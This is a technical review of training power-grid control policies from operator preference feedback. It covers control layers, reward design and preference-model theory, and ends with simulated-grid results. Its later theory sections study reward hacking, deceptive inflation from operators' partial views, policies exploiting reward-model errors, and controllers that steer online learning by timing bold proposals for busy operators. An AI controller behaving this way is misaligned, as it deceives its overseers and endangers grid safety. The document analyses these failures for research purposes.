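# Training control policies for critical infrastructure from operator preference feedback

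## How grids are controlled and what operator feedback can change

Training control policies from operator preference feedback is a proposed way to build automatic control software for power grids and energy plants. A policy is a rule that maps the observed state of the system (demand, generator output, line flows) to an action, and a controller is the software that applies it. Engineers usually derive the policy from a formula they write themselves, typically a cost function with penalties for broken limits. Preference feedback adds the judgement of operators, the trained staff who run the system in real time from a control room. Operators compare, rank, rate or correct the controller's behaviour, and a learning program adjusts the policy to match their feedback. The method is attractive because operators know things the formulas leave out. Few researchers have tried it with working operators,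 so most of the relevant evidence comes from simulated grids, robots and other kinds of control-room automation.

### What a control room has to do

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan et al., 2020) reduces grid operation to three constraints that operators must meet everywhere on the network at all times.

Generation has to equal consumption at every moment. Frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, indicates this balance. It falls when generation is too low and rises when generation is too high, and a deviation of about 2 hertz would probably bring down the whole grid. Voltage has to stay within roughly 10% of its nominal value. The flow on each line has to stay below a thermal limit, because current heats the line and makes it sag towards the ground, where it can arc. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects it but shifts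 its power to the remaining lines, which may then overload too. This can start a blackout.

Under a rule called N-1 security, the grid must stay within these limits even after losing any single major component, such as a generator or a line. A line at 70% of its rating can therefore need attention if the failure of a neighbouring line would push it to 120%. Much of an operator's good work is guarding against faults that never happen, and a formula that counts only what happened leaves out that work.

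Kelly and colleagues list the remedies for an overloaded line from cheapest to most expensive: switching a line in or out, splitting or joining the busbars inside a substation (the metal bars to which lines and generators connect), changing the output of generators, and cutting off customers. Operators still choose among these largely by hand. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how operators at RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, think of a solution and test it in a simulation tool, relying mainly on experience to decide what is worth trying. Learning a different part of the system can take them months.

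### Control layers, from milliseconds to a day ahead

Several layers of control run a grid, working at different speeds. The figures in the table for governors and automatic generation control come from the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) by NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America. The dispatch and day-ahead figures come from *Multi-scale Transactive Control In Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (Chassin and Djilali, 2017).

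| Layer | Time scale | Task | Who or what decides today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds | Disconnect equipment when a fault occurs | Automatic devices with preset thresholds |
| Generator governors | Seconds to about a minute | Stop a fall or rise in frequency | An automatic device at each generator |
| Automatic generation control | New signals every few seconds, effect over 1–10 minutes | Restore frequency and scheduled cross-border flows | Control-centre software, with manual adjustments by operators |
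| Real-time dispatch | 5–180 minutes | Set the output of generators, batteries and flexible loads | Optimisation software and market bids, with operators sending and changing instructions |
| Topology actions | As needed, quick to carry out | Reroute power by switching lines or substation connections | Operators, by hand |
| Day-ahead planning | 12–24 hours | Choose which generators will run and prepare for outages | Scheduling software and human planners |

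Automatic generation control shows how little room some layers leave for human judgement. For each balancing area (the territory in which one organisation must match supply to demand) the software computes an area control error. Leaving out small corrections, NERC's formula is:

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets how much help the area is expected to give its neighbours when frequency drifts. In an example from NERC, an area has bought 300 MW but is drawing in 310 MW, its B is −50, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The exchange term is −10 MW and the frequency term is +5 MW, so the result is −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is slightly high. The software repeats this calculation at least every six seconds and signals the generators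 accordingly, without anyone approving the individual signals.

Topology actions are at the other extreme. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with European grid operators, reports 55 possible arrangements for a single substation with two busbars, four lines, two generators and one load, and more than 65,000 for larger substations. No known method finds the best arrangement for a whole grid of realistic size, so operators rely on what has worked before.

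*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) explains that separating the layers lets engineers treat stability, frequency and economics as separate problems. Batteries and solar inverters respond so fast that merging some of the layers has become attractive. According to the paper, however, a controller can safely exploit this speed only if its design model includes the physics, network coupling and limits that matter at that speed. The same condition presumably applies to a learned controller.

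Operator feedback would probably add little to the fastest layers, since nobody forms a preference about an event that is over in milliseconds. An operator could still review a recorded hour of automatic generation control and judge it as a whole. Feedback suits dispatch, topology and day-ahead planning best, because people already make or check those decisions and have views about them.

### Learning from reward

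Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the learning program observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Over many trials it shifts the policy towards actions that earn a high total reward, in which later rewards usually count a little less than earlier ones.

Suppose a town needs 100 MW. A wind farm offers 90 MW without fuel cost, but over a line rated for 80 MW, and a local gas plant supplies the rest at $60 per megawatt-hour, or $5 per megawatt for each five-minute step. The state is the demand, the available wind and the flow on the line. The action is how much wind power to accept. The reward is minus the gas bill, minus a penalty for every megawatt above the line's rating. A policy that accepts all the wind needs only $50 of gas power per step but overloads the line by 10 MW. A policy that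 accepts 80 MW of wind stays within the rating but needs $100 of gas power. If the engineer sets the penalty at $4 per excess megawatt, gas and penalty for the first policy total $90, so the program learns to overload the line. If the penalty is $10, they total $150, and the program learns to stay within the rating.

The learning works equally well in both cases, and the only difference is a number that somebody had to choose. Real reward functions contain several such numbers. Marchesini and colleagues score each five-minute step with a weighted sum of three terms: keeping the grid running, spare capacity on the lines and economic cost. The weights determine how much the policy sacrifices on one term to improve another.

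Control policies cannot learn by trial and error on a live grid, so, as Kelly and colleagues note, they train in simulators. A policy therefore learns only from conditions the simulator produces.

### A hydropower reward that resisted writing

Picking the numbers is harder when the aims have no price. *Optimizing Energy Production Using Policy Search and Predictive State Representations*, by Grinberg, Precup and Gendreau, studies four hydroelectric sites that the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec runs along one river. Each week the policy sets the turbines at the three upstream sites to produce as much power as possible, subject to three rules that protect fish. Flow at the lowest site must stay above a minimum so that fish can pass. In weeks 43 to 45, that flow should also stay nearly steady, within 35 cubic metres per second, so that they can spawn. One reservoir should hold at least 1,360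 million cubic metres of water, a rule the researchers ranked below the other two.

The reward was the year's power output minus a weighted penalty for breaking each rule, and the penalty grew disproportionately with the size of the breach. In tests on 54 years of river data, Hydro-Québec's existing method broke the spawning rule in 22% of years. A new policy without forecasts of incoming water broke it in 28% of years, but the average breach was less than a quarter as large. An exponent and a weight in the formula determine whether frequent small breaches count as worse than rarer large ones, although a biologist would need to judge which does more harm to spawning. Adding forecasts reduced breaches to 3.7% of years and produced nearly half a percent more power than the existing method.

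In *Learning Decisions from Preferences*, a lecture at McGill University, Precup uses the project as an example of how hard rewards are to write. The team spent a long time on the formula, and Precup notes that "reward hacking is a major issue", meaning that a policy earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Methods that treat the rules as constraints, or that penalise risk, did not help much, because their settings were no easier to tune than the reward. The team ended up using a randomised search over simple policies and built much expert knowledge into the policies themselves. For instance, they gave weeks 41 to 43 their own settings so that the reservoirs would not be too full when the spawning season began. Precup also points out that if one aim strictly outranks another, so that the lesser one only breaks ties, no reward function can express the ranking exactly.

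Grinberg and colleagues report that practitioners also judge a schedule by criteria that the problem statement may not contain, and that large weekly swings in turbine speed are undesirable and hard to explain to an operator. The reward had no term for smoothness, but the new policy was smoother than the old one because of its simple mathematical form. An operator shown both schedules could have picked the smoother one without having to state what smoothness is worth in megawatts, which is the basic argument for preference feedback. The study collected no such comparisons, so it remains unknown whether they would have produced a better policy.

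### What operators can tell a learner

Take a controller that proposes to relieve an overloaded line by cutting a wind farm's output by 30 MW. An operator can respond in several ways:

- **Rating:** give the plan a score, say 4 out of 10.
- **Pairwise comparison:** see two plans and say which is better, or that they are equal.
- **Choice from a list:** pick the best of five plans.
- **Correction:** start from the proposed plan and improve it, perhaps by cutting only 15 MW and switching a line.
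- **Demonstration:** handle the situation from the beginning, without a proposal.
- **Logged override:** reject the action during a live shift and issue a different one, while the control system records both.

Most methods use such responses to fit a reward model, a function that scores states and actions and replaces the hand-written reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use ratings to train the model to predict the score. They use comparisons and corrections to train it to score the preferred behaviour higher, through a formula that converts differences in score into probabilities of being preferred. They treat a demonstration as better than random behaviour, which gives the model little information in a control room, where almost any competent action beats random switching. Several of these feedback types trained policies well in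 their experiments, but the tasks were simulated walking, driving and robot manipulation, and a program, not people, generated the feedback.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret all of these forms of feedback as choices from a set of options, in which a person is more likely to pick options with higher reward. Even switching a robot off is such a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. This reasoning makes an override usable as training data.

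Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody has recorded the options a person chose from, the learner has to guess them, and a wrong guess distorts the inferred reward. For example, an operator might override a plan by starting a gas plant because the cheaper hydro unit is out for repair. If the log omits the repair, the override looks like a preference for gas.

Robotics researchers already train policies on human overrides. *OHP-RL* (2026) records each override as a preference for the human's action over the one the policy proposed in the same state. But *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses real human interventions in robot manipulation and finds that the corrections are often suboptimal. Neither study involves a grid, but a grid operator with several alarms sounding may well take the first adequate action without looking for the best one.

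### Training, adjusting and approving

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that people may interact with a learning system at various stages of its training and deployment. The stage matters a great deal in a control room, because the same click on a screen can serve quite different purposes at different stages.

Offline training happens before the controller has any influence on the grid. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (2026) applies it to the calculation that sets generator outputs at the lowest cost within network limits. A large language model turns written operating requirements into feedback for the policy, and experts can inspect and revise that feedback during training to keep corrupted feedback from steering the policy systematically away from its intended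 behaviour. Whatever the source of the feedback, engineers can take their time testing the finished policy and can refuse to install it.

Adjusting a policy already in service removes the pause for testing before deployment. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes a robot that learns from human interventions while it works, with updated policies taking over between attempts at a task. A grid runs continuously, so it has no such breaks. If its controller learned from every shift, tests done on Monday would no longer fully cover the policy running on Friday.

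When an operator accepts or refuses a single recommendation, the controller's policy need not change, and the next proposal can come from the same rule as before. Some tools already in control rooms avoid the yes-or-no format. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, GridOptions, which gives operators evidence for and against a range of options. Success with such a tool is only indirect evidence about a controller that acts alone, because a person using the tool still judges each action before it takes effect.

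Operators' approvals can become training data. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose a framework that includes functions for collecting operators' feedback and learning from their actions. Once a company stores approvals and retrains on them, the policy learns how to run the grid in general from actions that operators may have judged good enough only for the next ten minutes.

### What "safely" means

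The question is whether training on operators' preferences can produce a controller that is safe to use on critical infrastructure. A safe controller keeps flows, voltages and frequency within their limits in both normal and rare conditions, including after the loss of any single component, during a storm, and in combinations of outages that no operator has rated. Good average performance cannot establish this, because a month of ordinary days will outweigh 15 disastrous minutes in almost any average.

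Feedback is also hardest to get for rare conditions, because operators have seen few of them to compare from experience. According to Marot and colleagues, expert operators, who handle familiar situations quickly and by intuition, can become overconfident and overlook unusual information. Their judgements may therefore be least reliable in rare conditions, where a controller also has the fewest judgements to learn from.

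## Theory: what comparisons reveal about an operator's aims

When an operator picks one plan over another, the choice shows which plan looked better, but training a controller requires a score for every state and action it may meet. Almost every method that turns choices into scores uses the same formula, the Bradley-Terry model. Theorems about this formula apply to any learner that uses it, including a grid controller, provided their assumptions hold. The experiments have mostly used simulated tasks, robots and language models, so any conclusions about grid controllers must be inferred from them.

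### From choices to a reward model

Give each plan a reward r and a weight exp(r), which is always positive. The model assumes that an operator picks plan A over plan B with a probability equal to A's share of the combined weight:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) leaves only the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

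When two plans have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% chance that the operator chooses either one. The chance of choosing the plan with the higher reward rises to 73% when the difference is 1 and 90% when it is 2.2. Conversely, if an operator chooses one plan over another at a rate P, the implied reward difference is ln(P / (1 − P)). The reward for a plan with many time steps is the sum of the rewards at each step. Some versions multiply the difference by a factor β, which represents how reliably a person picks the better plan.

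To fit a reward model, the learning program minimises a loss. Let y be 1 if the operator chose A and 0 if the operator chose B. The loss for one comparison is:

Loss = −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

If the model predicts A with 90% probability, the loss is 0.11 when the operator chooses A and 2.30 when the operator chooses B. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference is P − y, where P is the predicted probability of A and y is 1 if the operator chose A and 0 if the operator chose B. A choice with a high predicted probability therefore changes the fit very little, while one with a low predicted probability changes it a lot. With enough data and a flexible model, training makes the predicted probabilities match the observed shares of choices. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also allow y = 0.5 for a tie.

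*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every sequence of states, up to a constant, if people see everything that happens and choose according to the formula. Adding the same constant to every plan's reward doesn't change their ranking, so under these ideal conditions the learner has enough information to find the best policy.

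But the formula estimates the size of a preference from how consistently people choose one option over another. If an operator always prefers a normal state to an overload and an overload to a blackout, both choice rates are 100%, which the formula can match only with infinite differences in reward. Fitting programs keep rewards finite by penalising large values, and the strength of that penalty largely determines how much worse a blackout is than an overload in the fitted rewards. A controller needs the relative sizes of these differences to decide whether a guaranteed small overload is better than a 1% risk of a blackout.

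The formula also rules out circular preferences, which people have when different attributes dominate different comparisons (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026). An operator might prefer plan A to plan B because it is cheaper, B to C because it needs less switching, and C to A because it leaves more spare capacity on the lines. If each preference holds 70% of the time, the best fit gives all three plans the same reward, and the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every comparison.

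### When operators disagree

Suppose two equally large groups of operators compare plans A and B. One group prefers A 90% of the time and the other 50%. Pooled, they prefer A 70% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their answers gives a difference in value of 0.85 between the plans. Fitting each group separately gives 2.20 and 0, so the pooled value describes neither. It is also below their average of 1.10, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens towards 100%, which makes strong preferences count for less.

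The effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose eight operators in ten find plan B better than plan A by 1 unit, while the other two find it worse by 10 because they know a substation it relies on tends to fail in wet weather. On average B is worse by 1.2 units, but it wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons, because a comparison does not record how strongly anyone prefers one option to the other. Pooling does not distort the ranking if the differences between people act like random noise of the same kind for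 every option, but differences that come from knowledge of one particular substation do not act that way. Voters under Borda count can also gain by misreporting, so an operator who knows that the answers will train a controller could promote a favourite plan by ranking its closest rival last.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of possible scores to each option instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree, or that something missing from the data affects their answers. They tested this on chatbot data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harm. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A model that scored each reply near the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A grid controller trained this way might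 avoid plans that a minority of operators strongly reject.

Comparisons alone do not fix the scale of a model that gives each option an average score and a spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that multiplying every average and every spread by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The scale matters if engineers want to add the learned score to a cost in dollars. It can be fixed by asking two extra questions about each option on its own: whether it meets a lower threshold, and whether it meets a higher one.

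An even split between A and B is also ambiguous. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous either-or answers look identical in three cases: everyone wavers, half the people firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody has a preference and the form forces a guess. A "no preference" button identifies the last case, and asking the same person twice separates the other two. In the example with 90% and 50%, two randomly chosen operators disagree 42% of the time, while one operator asked twice gives a different answer 34% of the time on average. The gap of 8 percentage points comes entirely from the lasting difference between the groups. The method assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, so if operators remember their first answers, disagreement will look more permanent than it is.

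Telling the three cases apart can take many answers. Under the bounds that Saravanan and colleagues prove, about 61,000 anonymous answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 answers with the extra button are enough for one pair of plans, with a margin of 0.1 on the paper's scales and 95% confidence. In their synthetic tests, 512 anonymous answers and at most 64 of each other kind were enough, but few control rooms have even 512 operators to ask.

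In a control room, however, each answer comes from a known operator. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that nobody can sort raters into groups when they are unlabelled and may give only one comparison each. An operator with a login who answers hundreds of questions is a much easier case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes two ways to model raters separately, giving each person either their own reliability β or their own reward model. An operator who splits 50–50 on every question probably has a low β, whereas one who splits 50–50 on one pair of plans but is decisive elsewhere probably finds those two plans equally good.

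*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to estimate the average preference from response times when the data doesn't identify who made each comparison. In a live control room, interruptions such as phone calls would make those times unreliable.

None of these methods determines whose aims the controller should serve. The review leaves open whether the controller should serve the average of the operators' aims, a subgroup, each individual, or a compromise that is robust to their differences. Safety may be a reason to give extra weight to the operators who know the equipment. Simulator studies are needed to measure how much working operators disagree.

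### States too rare to ask about

If a dangerous condition arises in 1 of every 10,000 five-minute intervals, it occurs about once every five weeks. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons include it at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 9.5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 comparisons. Even then, a single example provides little information, because each answer carries at most one bit, as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) points out.

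The reward model will still score the dangerous condition by extrapolating from ordinary ones. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025), a paper on language models, argues that reward models tend to be overconfident and inconsistent in rarely rated situations, and that a policy can exploit this.

Active querying, in which the program chooses the questions, makes better use of an operator's time. A common method keeps several reward models that all fit the answers so far and looks for a pair of plans, A and B, for which the models make confident but opposite predictions. If one model predicts a 90% chance that the operator will prefer A and another predicts 10%, the answer will provide about 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If both predict 50%, the answer will provide none.

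In simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), choosing questions at random took 958 answers to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%. Choosing them by expected information took 563, and a method that also looked ahead took 413. However, the expected-information method without lookahead lost its advantage as the number of outcome dimensions grew, and eventually did worse than random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result with language models. The outcomes of a grid plan have many dimensions, so reductions of this size can't be assumed without a test.

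Operators also cannot stop after every training step to answer a question. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that avoids this by collecting many trajectories first, then selecting only the most informative questions, in batches that people can answer in parallel. A utility could run such a batch as a training exercise for its operators.

Active querying helps only if the dangerous condition is in the pool of candidate questions. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, therefore generate the scenarios. Their program learns how the environment behaves and generates four kinds of behaviour for a person to label: behaviour that gets conflicting scores from the reward models, behaviour that gets very high scores, behaviour that gets very low scores, and behaviour unlike anything seen before.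 Labelling high-scoring behaviour exposes mistakes that a policy would exploit, and low-scoring behaviour provides examples of danger without anyone having to experience it. In a simple navigation task, the method learned to recognise every unsafe state and the resulting agent never entered one, while agents trained with the older methods failed 75% of the time. The users were simulated and always knew which states were unsafe.

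In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) also change the environment. Their program alters a map until people with different priorities would choose clearly different routes, then has a person pick the better one. The method assumes that designers already know which features matter and need to learn only their weights, but in a control room the problem is often a feature that designers have left out.

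Grid engineers already simulate the loss of each major component, because N-1 security requires it. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 such cases, which is manageable, but it also has 499,500 pairs of simultaneous losses. Storms and maintenance multiply these further, so somebody has to decide which combinations to show operators. Generated emergencies may also have the flaws that *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes in driving, where they may cover only a narrow set of dangerous cases and may contain artefacts that bias the planner.

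### Judging what the screen shows

An operator rates a plan by what the displays show, while a policy in a simulator can have access to the full state. Suppose a plan relieves the lines on the operator's screen by pushing power through a smaller, unmeasured line, which then overloads. The plan's true value is −50. The operator sees healthy lines, puts the chance of a hidden overload at 5%, and would value the plan at 10 without one, so its expected value to the operator is 7. A second plan, worth 5, leaves a visible line close to its limit. The operator will prefer the first plan 88% of the time, and more comparisons of the same kind will only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong ranking.

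In their mathematical analysis of this problem, Lang and colleagues assume that people choose according to the expected reward given what they can see, and that the learner treats these choices as if people had seen everything. Training then rewards how good events look. Suppose the trained policy is not the best one, and the best policy would not have won the highest approval. If each state always produces the same display, the trained policy has at least one of two faults. With deceptive inflation, people overestimate its results more than they would the best policy's. With overjustification, the policy gives up real value so that people underestimate it less. For example, a grid controller might run an expensive reserve plant just because this makes the margin look reassuring on screen. Neither fault requires intention, since training favours whatever gets approval.

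The obvious fix is to model what operators believe when they look at their screens. In four small software-installation tests with simulated feedback, learning that accounted for people's beliefs found the best policy in three, while ordinary learning never found it. But even a perfect model of those beliefs can leave the reward ambiguous. If two outcomes always look the same, the learner can infer only their average value, weighted by how likely the operator thinks each one is, and cannot tell which one the operator would strongly object to. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the model of beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

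Showing operators more is probably the better remedy. During offline training, engineers can display the simulator's full record, including lines that have no meters in the real grid, and the result of every N-1 test. But *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that a person may receive all the information and still be unable to work out the features that matter. Operators can't read thousands of line flows for each of two plans, so the display has to summarise them, and operators won't see whatever the summary omits.

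People's answers also depend on how they divide their attention. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) changes the Bradley-Terry formula to give each feature its own attention weight in each question. For an operator, a flashing alarm might have a high weight and a slow voltage drift a low one. The learner needs assumed values for these weights before the operator sees a question, so errors in them lead to wrong conclusions about the operator's aims.

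### Good outcomes from bad decisions

Some consequences of a plan appear only after an operator has rated it. For example, a plan that empties a battery at four in the afternoon looks good until the evening peak in demand. *RLHS* (2025) studies this problem in chatbots that advise customers. Training on immediate satisfaction can teach a chatbot to raise people's expectations without improving their results. The paper addresses this with hindsight simulation, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge.

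One outcome is a poor guide to a risky decision. Suppose that a plan saves $1,000 but has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage. On average it loses $9,000. If operators judge the plan by what happened, they will see a saving 99 times in 100 and prefer the plan to a cautious one in those cases. The fitted difference between the two plans is then ln 99, or about 4.6, in favour of the risky one. Control-room records have the same weakness, since each logged decision has only one recorded outcome.

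A fairer display would show the operator many simulated continuations of the same plan and the probability of each, including continuations in which components covered by N-1 security are lost. The operator could then judge the plan by its risks. This requires reasonable probabilities for rare failures. Each comparison also takes longer, so an operator can make fewer of them.

Recording length also matters. Mu and colleagues prove that comparisons of short recordings agree with comparisons of the whole future if the recordings differ by enough, and the required difference shrinks as the recordings get longer. With five-minute steps and a learner that discounts each later step by a further 1%, the required difference for one-hour recordings is about eight times the largest difference possible in an hour. No pair of recordings can meet the condition until they are nearly six hours long. The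 bound covers the worst case, and many one-hour comparisons will still give the right answer, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Pushing an imperfect reward model too hard

Every reward model has errors, and a policy trained to maximise its score will seek out the errors in its own favour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

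| Output | How often it occurs before training | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model looks useful on ordinary data because the third output rarely occurs and the model ranks the first above the second. A policy that maximises the score will always choose the third, so average true quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4 while the average score rises.

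*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) measures how selecting answers by score affects their true quality. The experiment generates N candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. When a learned model did the scoring, true quality rose until N reached about 512, then collapsed to 0.10 at N = 2,048, although the model's scores kept rising. When a program tested the candidates by running them, quality rose steadily to 0.83. Reinforcement learning in a simulator can try millions of actions, so a controller could plausibly optimize against its reward model at least as strongly.

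The harm from optimising against a learned reward model depends on the model's largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises theoretical results showing that further optimisation keeps helping if extreme errors are rarer than truly excellent options. If extreme errors are more common, the top scores come mostly from errors, and optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Grid data makes the second case a risk, because a model that has seen only ordinary days may be accurate on most states and very wrong on a few.

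Developers of language models limit the damage from extrapolation by penalising a policy for moving far from its starting point, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. A utility could do the same, with its existing dispatch rules as the starting point. In robotics, *OHP-RL* also discourages extrapolation by training a gate that reduces the influence of human preferences in states where nobody intervened.

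Power grids have a further defence against over-optimisation, because engineers can check much of what matters with physical calculations. A power-flow calculation, for example, shows whether a plan overloads a line. Engineers can use such calculations to check the thermal, voltage and N-1 limits, enforce those limits with a safety layer, and use preferences only to choose among plans that pass. A policy could still exploit mistakes in the model learned from preferences, but it would have less room to do harm. This defence is the most convincing one, but it covers only the limits that the simulator models correctly.

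Learning during operation adds another risk. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn. A grid controller that retrains on approvals could, for example, learn to make its boldest proposals when operators are busiest and approve most quickly. The paper defines a condition, unriggability, that rules out such steering. Learning from approvals would probably violate it, because the controller's own proposals determine what operators judge. Fixing the questions in advance and training offline avoids most of the problem.

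### What the theorems guarantee, and where control rooms fall outside them

Some results cover the whole path from comparisons to a policy, not just fitting a reward model. In *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) study many controllers on a network, each of which sees only its neighbourhood, as controllers in different parts of a grid might. Each controller changes its policy slightly at random, runs the old and new versions from a fresh start, and asks several people which result was better. Dai, Wang and colleagues prove that the policies converge towards a point where no small change would improve them much, though this point may be far from the best policy. The proof also needs many evaluators per comparison. With the Bradley-Terry formula and 100 evaluators for each pair, the guaranteed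 upper bound on the average error in the estimated reward difference is still above 1.2, which is larger than the pooled difference of 0.85 in the earlier example.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds the error of a learner that must estimate the true state from noisy measurements. One part of the bound shrinks with more comparisons, but another comes from mistakes in the learner's model of the system, which more comparisons do not reduce. For the second part to stay bounded, the proof requires the effect of the system's past to fade quickly: from any two states, the same action must lead to overlapping sets of likely next states. A grid fails this condition however good the measurements are, because a line that is out of service now will almost certainly still be out in five minutes, and a line in service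 will almost certainly still be in service, so the sets barely overlap. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning might still work, but without this guarantee.

| Result | Main assumptions | What a control room breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited comparisons determine total rewards up to a constant (Lang and colleagues, after Skalse and colleagues) | People see the full state and choose by the formula, with one shared reward | Screens are partial and operators differ |
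| Pooled comparisons rank options by average benefit (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Differences between people act like the same noise for every option | Operators know different things about particular equipment |
| Preferences can recover the best trade-offs among several aims (Mu and colleagues) | A perfect teacher whose preferences never change or run in circles | People tire, learn and change their minds |
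| Reward error falls with more comparisons, down to a level set by model error (Zolnouri and Cayci) | The model has the right form and the system forgets its past quickly | Outages last for hours or days |
| Policies approach a point that small changes barely improve (Dai and colleagues) | A known choice formula, visits to every state, fresh starts and many evaluators | A live grid allows no fresh starts, and operators are few |

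Some of these assumptions hold again in a simulator, because it can restart from any state, enter dangerous ones and show operators everything it contains. Operators may still disagree, though, and a simulator cannot give them experience of events they have never handled.

Even when every assumption holds, the convergence results cannot establish safety. They concern expected total reward, which is an average, and do not bound how often a policy breaks a limit. Assurance of safety has to come from limits that engineers enforce separately and from tests of the finished controller.

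## Simulation experiments: training with feedback and enforcing limits

Researchers have used simulated grids to train policies with feedback and to block actions that would break a limit. These experiments test the learning methods directly, but formulas and language models supplied most of the feedback, so any conclusions about working operators are inferences. In the study closest to operator feedback, human experts corrected a language model's scores.

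### Language-model scores with expert corrections

In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues train a dispatch policy on two standard test grids with 30 and 118 buses. A bus is a point where lines, generators and loads connect. Each simulated day has 24 hourly steps. At each step the policy observes the demand and the previous generator outputs, then sets the power and voltage of every generator. Training repeats the following loop:

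1. The policy chooses an action, with some random noise so that it explores, and the simulator calculates the resulting flows and voltages.
2. The program computes a physics reward, r_env. This is minus the generation cost, minus penalties for overloaded lines, voltages out of range, generator outputs that change too fast, and generators outside their limits for reactive power (the part of the power flow that supports voltage).
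3. Every so many steps, a language model receives the state, the action, the result and a set of written operating rules, and returns a score, Φ. Between these queries the program reuses the latest score.
4. If the score looks doubtful, an expert reads a summary of recent steps and can change either the score or the instructions for later scoring. Severe or repeated violations trigger a review, as does a run of low scores or a mismatch between the score and the physical result.
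5. The program adds the two parts together, r = βr_env + αΦ, and updates the policy.

Someone must also choose the weights β and α. Reusing scores rewards or penalizes actions that the language model never scored, based on the scores of earlier actions. After training, the policy runs without the language model or the expert.

Tu and colleagues compared three versions of the policy:

| Grid | Feedback added to the physics reward | Violation rate (standard deviation) | Operating cost |
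|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | None | 7.41% (0.16) | 577 |
| 30 buses | Language-model scores | 4.26% (0.29) | 555 |
| 30 buses | Scores with expert correction | 2.53% (0.54) | 613 |
| 118 buses | None | 9.61% (1.56) | 212,000 |
| 118 buses | Language-model scores | 9.33% (1.18) | 142,000 |
| 118 buses | Scores with expert correction | 8.29% (1.15) | 178,000 |

The violation rate is the share of all line, voltage, reactive-power and ramping limits that the grid breaks at a given step. The standard versions of the small and large grids have roughly 80 and 400 such limits. So even with expert correction, the policy was breaking about two limits in a typical hour on the small grid and about 33 on the large one. The rate does not measure how large the breaches were, and none of the limits covered N-1 security.

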